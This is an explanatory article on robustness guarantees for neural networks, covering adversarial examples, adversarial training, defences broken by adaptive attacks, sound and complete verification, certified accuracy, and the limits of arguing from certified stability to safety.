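# Robustness guarantees for neural networks and what they contribute to AI safety

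## Neural networks, adversarial inputs and the limits of testing

A robustness guarantee is a proof that a neural network's output stays the same, or changes by no more than a stated amount, for every input in a stated set. Interest in such proofs grew after 2013, when researchers found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input could make an accurate network fail. The finding matters for safety because networks are already used where a wrong output can hurt someone. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) mentions the perception systems of autonomous vehicles and software that helps radiologists read medical images.

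### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. For a grey picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, the input is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. The function works in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear step. The usual step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer of these units computes max(0, Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights and b the list of constants.

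A small example has an input of two numbers, (0.6, 0.4), and a layer of two units. The first unit subtracts the second number from the first and gets 0.2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The second unit subtracts the first number from the second and gets −0.2, which the ReLU changes to 0. If these two outputs are the scores of classes A and B, the network predicts A with a margin of 0.2.

A training algorithm sets the weights of a real network by starting from random values and adjusting them, over many labelled examples, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The resulting networks can be large. Even the small ones in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) have between 400 and 107,496 ReLUs.

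Neural networks are mainly used for classification and regression. A classifier gives each class a score and returns the class with the largest score, so it fails when a wrong class has the largest score. A regression network returns a number, such as the distance to the car ahead or the angle of a control surface. That number is rarely exactly right, so the network's designers have to say how large an error they will tolerate.

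### Measuring a small change

A "small" change to an input is one with a small norm, which is a mathematical measure of size. The two most common norms in this field are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number.

Raising or lowering each pixel of a four-pixel image by 0.1 makes a change with an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 0.2, the square root of 4 × 0.01. Changing only one pixel, by 0.2, gives the same ℓ2 size but doubles the ℓ∞ size. The two sizes can differ more on bigger images, where a change of 0.1 to each of 784 pixels has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 2.8. For small colour photographs, a common test limit is an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini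 and Wagner, 2018) equates to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 256.

Even the two-number network above is vulnerable to changes in its input. Changing the input from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.55), a change of ℓ∞ size 0.15, makes class B win by 0.1. No change of ℓ∞ size below 0.1 can make class B win, because the two numbers start 0.2 apart and each can close less than half of the gap. This argument is short because the network has only two inputs and two units, and it is harder to make for real networks, which have thousands of each.

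### The discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network err. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard illustration, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second photograph that a person cannot tell from the first.

The idea has roots in computer security, where researchers were studying how spammers get past learned filters by 2004 and 2005 (*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, 2023). *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) turned evasion into a general search for the input, within a fixed distance of the original, that the classifier scores as least suspicious. The attack made a simple classifier label a handwritten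 3 as a 7. In tests on detectors of malicious PDF files, one common type failed almost every time after five to ten small additions to a file.

Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than the other detectors. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions of the network's score, where the search for evasive files stopped because it had no slope to follow. When they also drew the search towards files that looked legitimate, it succeeded far more often, so the apparent robustness had come from a weakness in the search.

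Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and image they tested, they found a change to the image that was hard to see but made the network misclassify it. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the altered images.

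They then compared changes found by search with random ones, using a digit classifier that misread 2% of unaltered test images. Changes found by search, with a root mean square of 0.062 per pixel, raised its error rate to 100%. Random noise of almost the same size, 0.06, produced an error rate of 2.2%. Even when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, a classifier was still right about half the time.

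A simple linear classifier shows why adversarial changes do more damage than random noise of the same size. Suppose its score is a sum over 784 pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Someone who knows the weights can lower the score by 7.84 by moving every pixel 0.01 in the direction that reduces it. Random moves of 0.01 mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by only √784 × 0.01, or 0.28. Random noise therefore has to be about 28 times larger to do the same damage. In general the factor is about √d, where d is the number of input values. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves this for linear classifiers, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend it to non-linear ones whose boundaries between classes are flat enough. For the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the factor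 is around 400.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied attacks between random noise and a full search. If an attacker may search only within a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions, the change needed to fool the network is just ten times the worst-case one. In their tests on four image networks, the measured averages stayed within about 10% of the theory's predictions. A limited search can therefore achieve most of the effect of a full one, which is evidence against adversarial examples being rare.

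Searching for adversarial examples also takes little computation. Training software already computes the gradient, the list of slopes that describes how the loss responds to each number, and an attacker can use the same calculation to find which way to push each pixel. Ordinary test images are almost never adversarial by chance. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability that lie close to practically every image, but said they did not know how common the pockets were. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth is not the cause.

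### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to put adversarial examples into the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this idea, adversarial training, its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image, ε for the largest change allowed and L for the loss. The inner part of the formula is the highest loss that any permitted change to an image can cause. Training adjusts the weights to make the average of this worst loss over the training images, written 𝔼, as small as possible.

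If anyone could compute the inner maximum exactly, a small enough value would guarantee that the network labels that image correctly under every permitted change. In practice, training relies on a search called projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moves back inside the permitted range whenever a step leaves it, and may start again from several random points. The true maximum is at least as high as the loss this search finds, and possibly higher. For example, the search might stop at a change with a loss of 0.3, where the label is still right, while another permitted change has a loss of 2.5 and flips the label. Adversarial training therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a low value for that bound doesn't rule out a permitted change that flips the label.

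Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that one can "never be certain" that an attack finds the most harmful input, but they had evidence that their search worked well. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around a single image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated, far worse points might still exist. Their best digit classifier kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they ran. Accuracy under attack was 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

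### Defences that passed their tests and failed later

Adversarial training has held up better than other defences. Dozens of others cleaned the input, added randomness or tried to detect tampering, and many looked excellent until somebody designed an attack specifically for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) starts its account of this history with Carlini and Wagner, who evaded ten published detection methods.

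Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them appeared strong because they spoiled the gradient. Some included a processing step that has no usable slope, some altered the input at random, and some ran such a long chain of computation that the slope shrank to nothing or blew up. A gradient search then stalls, as it did on Biggio's flat regions, but the bad inputs are still there. By using workable approximations of the slope, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. When tested on their own, those six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy against changes no larger than their inventors had allowed. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47%.

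The same paper lists signs that an attack is failing because its search is weak rather than because the network is robust. One sign is a success rate below 100% when the attacker may change the image without any limit. Every classifier must fail under those conditions, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. An attack that falls short is therefore a poor one, and its failures under tighter limits provide little evidence about the defence.

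By 2020 researchers routinely tried to attack their own defences with methods fitted to them, but the defences were still being broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, even though the developers of each had tried this kind of testing. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and they concluded that such testing cannot be automated. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe most defences as responses to particular attacks, so an attacker needs to find only one route that nobody has covered. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still counts adversarial training as robust in practice, although the method scales poorly to large models, gives little protection against kinds of change it did not train on, and reduces accuracy on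 ordinary inputs.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

One example is enough to show that a network can be fooled, but showing that it cannot be fooled requires ruling out every permitted change. A failed attack rules out only the changes that were tested, and there are too many to test them all. If each of an image's 784 pixels has only three settings (up, down or unchanged), there are 3 to the power of 784 possible images, roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros, and real pixels have more settings than that.

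Even a very thorough search can miss adversarial inputs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to be robust almost everywhere while misclassifying certain inputs chosen in advance. They then attacked each network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, followed by a second suite of attacks, and kept the 206 planted inputs that the attacks failed to find. The networks had at most 75 input numbers. In the two networks they examined closely, the planted inputs lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly, so a search could easily miss them. Because these networks are artificial, they do not show how often ordinary networks have inputs that are this hard to find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes networks of this kind to catch programs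 that claim to have proved robustness where no proof can exist.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how often a standard search, projected gradient descent, misses adversarial inputs in ordinary networks. They wrote a program that, given enough time, either finds a harmful change to an input or proves that none exists, and compared the two methods on digit classifiers trained to be robust. For one network, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, projected gradient descent gave an error rate of 39.22%, counting test images misclassified with or without a change. The true rate was 48.98%, so the search had missed a harmful change for nearly one image in ten. It missed most often when the smallest harmful change was close to the size limit.

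With a limit of 0.1, on a network of the same design trained for that limit, the gap almost disappeared. The search gave 4.11%, and the true figure was 4.38%. A good search can therefore come very close, but only the exact calculation could show how close. That calculation also proved that no change within the limit would alter the answer for the remaining 95.62% of the images.

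## What a robustness guarantee asserts

Each proof that Tjeng and colleagues obtained for their digit classifier concerns one image, a set of permitted changes to that image, and a condition on the network's output. Every robustness guarantee has these three parts. The reference input, x, is the particular input, such as the image, around which the guarantee is stated. The input set, S, contains all the inputs for which the guarantee must hold. The output condition limits what the network may do on inputs in S.

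The input set is usually everything within some distance ε of x, measured in ℓ∞ or ℓ2, but any precisely defined set will do. An international standard on proving robustness (ISO/IEC, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a car and all the images that result from rotating it by up to 5 degrees. The standard also notes that such guarantees are local, so a proof about one photograph does not extend to the next one in the test set. Global guarantees, which cover all possible inputs, are harder to specify.

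Computer scientists call the condition on the input a precondition and the condition on the output a postcondition. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) uses "specification" for the two together. Each problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* consists of a precondition, a postcondition, a network and a time limit.

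### Classification and regression

For a classifier f, the guarantee is

$$\text{for all } x' \in S:\quad \arg\max f(x') = \arg\max f(x)$$

where argmax picks out the class with the largest score. The scores themselves may move, as long as the same class stays on top.

For a regression network, demanding an identical output would be pointless, because almost any change to the input moves the number a little. The guarantee therefore includes an output tolerance, δ:

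$$\text{for all } x' \in S:\quad |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta$$

The result can depend heavily on the size of the tolerance δ. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) studies a small network that steers a centimetre-scale glider by shifting its centre of mass. A verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute a stated property of a network, checked the output around each point in the training data. With inputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and changed by up to 0.001, it proved the property at 17.0% of the points under the strictest tolerance tested and at 98.5% under a tolerance ten times looser. Neither figure means much for safety until someone works out how large an error the glider can absorb.

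Both formulas compare the network's output with its own output at x. Other definitions compare it with the correct answer. Under the definition in *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, a network that misclassifies the reference input cannot be robust there. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, prefer the network's own output where possible, because using the correct answer mixes up accuracy and robustness. With their choice, a guarantee can hold around an input that the network misclassifies.

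A guarantee also depends on which network supplies the output at x. Some methods make a regression network more stable by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of the input. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, point out that earlier work on these methods guaranteed that the averaged output would stay close to the original network's output. The system in use runs the averaged version, so they define the guarantee around the averaged prediction instead.

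### From classes to margins

A class either changes or it doesn't, which makes it awkward to work with mathematically. The margin is easier to handle because it is a number. If c is the class that the network chooses at x, define

$$m(x') = f_c(x') - \max_{j \ne c} f_j(x')$$

The margin m is the score of class c minus the highest score among the other classes. The network predicts c wherever m is positive, so the classification guarantee holds if the lowest value of m over the input set is positive.

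Proving that a classifier is robust therefore means bounding numerical outputs. With ten classes, there are nine differences to bound, one for each rival class, and all nine must stay above zero. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) explain in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that any positive lower bound on the worst-case difference is enough. For example, a proof that the difference never falls below 0.05 proves robustness, even if the true minimum is 0.4.

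A tolerance on the scores can also guarantee the class. If no score moves by more than δ, the margin shrinks by at most 2δ, because the winner's score can fall by δ while a rival's rises by δ. The class therefore cannot change if the margin at x is greater than 2δ. It may change if the margin is smaller, so the two guarantees can give very different results in practice. For one of the networks that Casadio and colleagues trained on small pictures of clothing, a verifier proved that the outputs stayed within tolerance under every allowed perturbation for 100% of the test images. It proved that the class stayed correct for only 34%. The two results are compatible because a tolerance of more than half the margin allows the class to change, and because the classification test also required the correct label.

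### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

$$z_A = h_1 + h_2, \qquad z_B = h_1 - h_2 + 1$$

At the reference input (2, 1), the hidden units have values 3 and 1. The scores are 4 for class A and 3 for class B, so the network classifies the input as A with a margin of 1.

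Now let each input move by up to ε, which is a change of ℓ∞ size ε. The sum of the inputs stays between 3 − 2ε and 3 + 2ε, and their difference stays between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε. As long as ε is below 0.5, both are positive, so neither ReLU changes anything. Substituting gives

$$z_A = 2x_1, \qquad z_B = 2x_2 + 1, \qquad z_A - z_B = 2(x_1 - x_2) - 1$$

The margin is lowest, at 1 − 4ε, when the first input falls by ε and the second rises by ε. The prediction therefore stays class A for every ε below 0.25.

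| Largest change ε | Range of zA | Range of zB | Lowest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8 to 4.2 | 2.8 to 3.2 | 0.6 | A everywhere |
| 0.2 | 3.6 to 4.4 | 2.6 to 3.4 | 0.2 | A everywhere |
| 0.25 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 0 | tie at (1.75, 1.25) |
| 0.3 | 3.4 to 4.6 | 2.4 to 3.6 | −0.2 | B wins at (1.7, 1.3) |

The same calculation gives a regression guarantee if zA is the output of interest. Since zA equals 2x₁, it changes by at most 2ε. With an output tolerance of 0.3, for example, the guarantee holds for every ε up to 0.15.

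A radius is meaningful only with its norm, because the distance to the nearest failure depends on the norm. The closest point at which A no longer wins is (1.75, 1.25), which is 0.25 away in ℓ∞ but about 0.354 away in ℓ2.

This example took only a few lines because neither ReLU could switch between zero and a positive value inside the input set. When a unit can switch, the calculation splits into two cases, and each additional such unit can double the number of cases.

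### Robust networks and certifiable networks

Robustness is a property of the network. Brau and colleagues define certifiability as the ability to establish that robustness by computation, and a network can have either one without the other.

A linear classifier is always certifiable, because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the boundary between classes. If that distance is tiny, the classifier is certifiable but not robust. Adversarial training tends to produce the opposite case. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) states that adversarially trained networks usually withstand attacks better than networks trained for certification, but are generally difficult to verify.

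Whether a network can be certified also depends on the method of proof. Li and colleagues report that the most exact verifiers can prove high robustness for small networks trained to resist attacks, while most of the faster, approximate ones cannot. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that a network is vulnerable, since the verifier may have been too imprecise to prove that it is robust.

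### Verification and certification

Verification and certification are easy to confuse. Verification starts with a network, a reference input and a size ε, and checks whether the guarantee holds. Certification starts with only the network and the input, and returns a radius within which the guarantee holds. For the small network at (2, 1), verification succeeds at ε = 0.2, and the strongest possible certification is that A is safe for every ε below 0.25. A certified radius of 0.1 would also be valid but less informative. ISO/IEC make much the same distinction between a closed question ("is the variation under this threshold?") and an open one ("what is the largest stable domain?").

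Repeated verification at different perturbation sizes can produce a radius. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) checked each image at 14 sizes, from 0 to 16 steps on the usual brightness scale, and recorded the largest at which the proof succeeded. Brau and colleagues note that a verifier that always reaches an answer would make it possible to search faster by repeatedly halving the range. For the small network, one could test the midpoint of the range from 0 to 0.4, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. Ten tests would locate the boundary to within 0.0004. Each test can take a lot of computation on a large network, which is one reason to design networks whose radius comes directly from their scores.

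### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier can report that the property holds, give a counterexample, or return "unknown". It usually works by searching for an input that violates the property. For the small network with ε = 0.2, this would be an input within 0.2 of (2, 1) at which B's score is at least as large as A's. If the verifier can show that no such input exists, it has proved the guarantee.

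A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property is proved. Soundness makes a certificate worth having, but it does not by itself make a verifier useful, because a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

Many verifiers are sound but incomplete because they work with estimates of the margin. With ε = 0.2, the lowest margin in the small network is 0.2, so the guarantee is true. Suppose a quick method can establish only that the margin is at least −0.6. That bound is correct but does not rule out a change of class, so the verifier must return "unknown".

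Complete verification avoids this problem but can be slow. For ReLU networks it is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with network size. People who run complete verifiers therefore set time limits, and De Palma and colleagues observe that a verifier with a time limit is no longer complete in practice. Their worked example uses a small network with nine inputs, trained on breast-cancer data, and allows changes of up to 0.6 to selected inputs. The verifier proved that the prediction was stable when the first five inputs varied, found a counterexample when the sixth varied as well, and ran out of time when the seventh varied instead of the sixth.

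The scoring rules of the 2026 verification competition put heavy weight on soundness. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing would raise a program's expected score only if it were right more than 15 times in 16. When two programs disagree, the organisers place the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation. They can check its counterexample by running the network once, whereas a claim that no counterexample exists has no equally simple check.

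### Certain and probabilistic guarantees

Li and colleagues divide sound verification methods into deterministic ones, whose guarantees do not depend on chance, and probabilistic ones, whose guarantees have a small, stated probability of error. The leading probabilistic method is randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by majority vote over many noisy copies of it. Because the vote comes from a finite sample, an unlucky sample can produce a certificate that overstates robustness. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* used 100 noisy copies to select the class and 10,000 more to estimate its share of the vote, with an error probability of 0.001.

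The 0.001 is the probability that the sampling goes wrong and the method certifies something false, not the fraction of inputs in S that may be adversarial. If somebody ran the procedure on 1,000 reference inputs, none of them robust, the expected number of false certificates would be at most one. A correct certificate covers every member of S, just as a deterministic one does. Zhang and Frank's regression guarantee is probabilistic in the same way. Their bound is exact if certain averages are known exactly, but in practice they estimate those averages from samples, with a stated chance of error.

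"Probabilistic" can also refer to something weaker. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a property that requires randomly drawn pairs of nearby inputs to have close outputs with high probability. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, estimate an upper limit on a network's mean squared error when its inputs change by a given amount. Both measures suit ordinary noise, such as that from a worn sensor, but they allow exceptions inside the input set, and an adversary looks for those exceptions. A draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical testing (2025) accordingly calls methods that estimate the probability of a violation "not sound", in contrast to formal proofs.

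### Certified accuracy

A certificate covers only one reference input, so researchers usually compare networks by their certified accuracy over a whole test set. This is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a proof of robustness at a given radius. Certified accuracy has to be reported with the radius because it depends on it. At radius zero, it equals ordinary accuracy.

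Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. At the chosen radius, a verifier proves robustness for 700 of these, finds counterexamples for 150 and returns "unknown" for the other 100. Certified accuracy is 70%, because it counts the 100 unresolved images as failures. Any of those images may be robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly classified and robust, which lies between 70% and 80%.

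Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because attacks can miss adversarial examples. If it is close to verified accuracy, which is a lower bound, the true value is known to within a narrow range. A wide gap may come from a weak attack, a loose verifier or both.

The lower bound applies to the images in the test set. For new images, certified accuracy is an estimate, subject to the usual sampling error. If the certificates are probabilistic, the bound also has some chance of being wrong for the test set.

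### Why accuracy and confidence are no substitute

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracies averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran a leading verifier on 100 test digits for each network, allowing changes of up to 0.007 per pixel. On average it proved robustness for 54.3% of the digits, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. Choosing among these ten networks by accuracy would in effect mean choosing their robustness at random. The average also fell from 81.6% to 22.3% when the limit on changes rose from 0.006 to 0.008.

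Some of that spread may reflect how easy each network is to verify, since a proof that ran past the five-minute limit counted as a failure. But Casadio and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and proven robustness. For networks with ordinary training, a verifier could prove that the class stayed correct near the image for only 1.5% of the clothing images and 0.5% of a set of road signs. Testing with random changes would not have revealed this gap, because the output conditions held on more than 98% of inputs drawn at random from the input sets.

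A network's confidence is no better a substitute. Classifiers usually turn scores into percentages with the softmax function, which for two classes depends only on the margin. The small network's margin of 1 gives class A a confidence of 73%. Multiplying both scores by 10 raises the margin to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%. But the lowest margin is now 10 × (1 − 4ε), which still reaches zero at ε = 0.25, so the distance to the nearest failure has not changed. Consistently high confidence, or low entropy, can therefore be a misleading sign of greater robustness, though the draft standard on statistical testing lists it as one.

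Calibration is a different property from robustness. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. This match is measured as an average over the inputs the network ordinarily receives. Adversarial examples almost never occur among those inputs by chance, so a network can be well calibrated even if every ordinary input has an adversarial example close by.

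## The argument from robustness to safety

A proof that a network's output is stable does not by itself show that anyone is safer. The researchers who first adapted formal verification to neural networks nevertheless presented it as safety work, and others soon made a similar case for AI systems in general. Their argument depends on several assumptions that the proof does not establish, including that the network's original answer was right.

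### How robustness became a safety property

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) defines safety for a single decision of an image classifier. Ideally the classifier would agree with a human observer, but nobody can write a formal specification of how to recognise a car. It is easier to specify changes that should make no difference, such as scratches or a different camera angle. The user chooses a region around an image in which every image should belong to the same class, and the decision is safe if no permitted change within that region alters the network's answer. Taken literally, this definition makes a decision safe even if the network mistakes a car for a bird, provided that it does so throughout the region.

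*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) takes its example from aviation, where engineers had trained 45 small networks to replace a two-gigabyte table that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn away from other aircraft. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues objected that no finite set of tests can rule out faults between the tested points. Even 1.5 million random tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about two in a million encounters drawn in the same way go wrong. Since slight changes to an input can make a network err, Katz and colleagues called adversarial robustness "a safety consideration".

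*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) makes a similar case for security. Testing on naturally occurring inputs is enough for traditional applications, but guaranteeing security requires verifying how a model behaves on unusual inputs, and "so far we only know how to test".

In the best-known illustration, changing one pixel of a dashboard-camera image makes a network classify a red traffic light as green with 90% confidence. Kwiatkowska (2019), who presents the example in *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, calls it "somewhat artificial" because a real car's controller would also use other sensors.

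Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) argued in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* that standard tests measure average performance, whereas safety also depends on the worst case. When a single mistake can have large consequences, even a very small probability of failure is unacceptable. For example, a system that makes ten decisions a second and fails once in a million decisions will fail about every 28 hours. Kohli and colleagues also described agents that navigated mazes as well as people on average but could not find the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes. Those failures did not come from small changes to an input, so a robustness guarantee would not have prevented them. The argument for worst-case assurance therefore applies to more than robustness, and Kohli and colleagues also wanted to verify other properties, such as consistency with the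 laws of physics.

The same reasoning appealed to people concerned about much more capable AI. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, introduced an interview with Kohli by pointing out that a single mistake by a future autonomous system may have very large consequences. If one failure could do irreversible damage before anyone could respond, a good average record would offer little reassurance.

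More recent papers argue that guarantees are necessary for safety but not enough on their own. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls provable guarantees "essential" for critical decisions that a system takes autonomously. It recommends verification specifically for safety- and security-critical uses, because verification takes so much computation, and it assumes that safety also requires regulated processes and clear accountability. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes robustness certification as a "crucial part of safety assurance", but adds that its adoption lags behind the growing complexity of models.

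### Six premises

An argument that a robustness guarantee makes a system safer needs six premises:

1. The harm would come through a changed or erratic output, rather than through, say, the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.
2. The network's output at the reference input is right.
3. The right output stays the same, or nearly so, across the input set, as Huang and colleagues assume when they ask the user for a region in which a person would see only one class.
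4. The inputs that the system meets in use fall inside certified sets, which may fail if, for example, an attacker's changes are small in a different norm.
5. The proof is true of the running program, including its rounded arithmetic, as well as of the mathematical function.
6. Outputs within the tolerance keep the whole system safe, a question that Katz and colleagues left open when they deferred checking whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice actually avoids collisions.

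The guarantee itself concerns only the network's own output. The second and third premises connect it to the right answer, and for a regression network they do so by simple addition. Let g(x) be the right value at the reference input x, and let x′ be any other member of the input set. Then

$$|f(x') - g(x')| \;\le\; |f(x) - g(x)| + |f(x') - f(x)| + |g(x) - g(x')|$$

The left side is the network's error at x′. The terms on the right are its error at the reference input, the change in its output, and the change in the correct value. A robustness guarantee bounds only the change in the output, by the tolerance δ.

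Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and its estimate is guaranteed to stay within 0.5 metres of its estimate at the reference input. Suppose also that the true distance is the same across the input set. If the network is 1 metre out at the reference input, its error can't exceed 1.5 metres anywhere in the set. If it reports 35 metres there when the car is 20 metres away, the guarantee means its estimate never falls below 34.5 metres, so it can't be correct anywhere in the set.

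### Stability and correctness

The same problem arises in classification. A robustness guarantee establishes only stability. Correctness is a different condition, that the network's class matches the true one throughout the input set S:

$$f(x') = g(x')\ \text{ for all } x' \in S$$

Here f gives the class the network predicts, and g gives the true class. Stability implies correctness only if the network is right at x and the true class is the same throughout S. Brau and colleagues write that a model that is "confidently wrong" at a certified input remains so throughout the neighbourhood. Certifying correctness would require the model to have access to the true answer while in use, and they say no current approach comes close to providing it.

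Researchers do not always distinguish between the two conditions. Kwiatkowska and Zhang include the true label in their definition of local robustness but not in that of the maximal safe radius, the distance to the nearest change of class. A misclassified input can therefore have a large "safe" radius. In her 2025 talk, Kwiatkowska promised "provable guarantees on correctness", but the formal definition on the same slide requires only that the class does not change.

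Later in that talk she distinguished stability from a stricter standard, in which the network must match the true answer throughout the region. She reported a proof that, without assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, no algorithm can learn to meet this standard from a manageable number of examples, except in trivial cases.

The difference matters in practice once a system is in use, because the inputs it receives are unlabelled. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) deals with networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image, for example to mark which parts are road. Certificates for the share of correct pixels, or for the share of an object's pixels that the network misses, require the true labels. The paper therefore proposes a certificate of stability alone for use after deployment.

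In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) applied randomized smoothing to an ImageNet classifier, using 2,000 noisy copies of each image. At a radius of 0.14, the method certified the classifier's answers as stable for 70.06% of the images, but certified accuracy was only 56.08%. Under the usual definition of certified accuracy, the gap of 14 percentage points consists of images with a certified wrong answer, so about one certified answer in five was wrong even without an attacker.

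Some verified properties avoid this problem because they state what the right output is. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the aircraft networks never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. That proof doesn't depend on the network being right at any reference input. They could also compare the networks with the table the networks were meant to replace, and one attempted proof failed by producing an input on which a network and the table disagreed. Photographs have no such table, which is why robustness became the standard property to verify for image classifiers.

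### Certified adversarial examples

Cullen and colleagues make the most direct attack on the safety argument, holding that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their first theorem is that both correct and incorrect predictions can have certificates, so the existence of a certificate is not evidence of whether somebody has tampered with the input. For a deployed model, a certificate bounds only the distance to the nearest input that the network assigns to a different class, although researchers often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the input is itself adversarial, the network may classify that nearest input correctly.

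The two-input network from the previous section shows how this can happen. At (2, 1) it outputs class A, and no change of ℓ∞ size below 0.25 alters that output. Suppose the original input was (1.6, 1.4), which the network correctly classifies as B, with a score of 3.8 against 3.2 for A. An attacker raises the first number by 0.4 and lowers the second by 0.4, so the network receives (2, 1). It now outputs A, which is wrong but has a valid certificate. The certificate also guarantees that random disturbances smaller than 0.25 in ℓ∞ size will not restore the correct answer.

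Cullen and colleagues also give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class with 0.75 of the vote for every input. Randomized smoothing would certify every input with a radius of about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the added noise. The true radius is infinite because no change to the input can affect the output, yet the classifier is practically useless.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of a certificate and does not show that certificates are false. It matters because people may wrongly infer more from a certificate than it guarantees. Cullen and colleagues warn that certified defences may provide more "security theater" than security. A company that believes its model is guaranteed against adversarial examples may see no need for other protection, and managers without technical training may overestimate what the guarantee covers. Cullen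 and colleagues also worry that published certificates can help attackers by showing them where adversarial examples cannot be.

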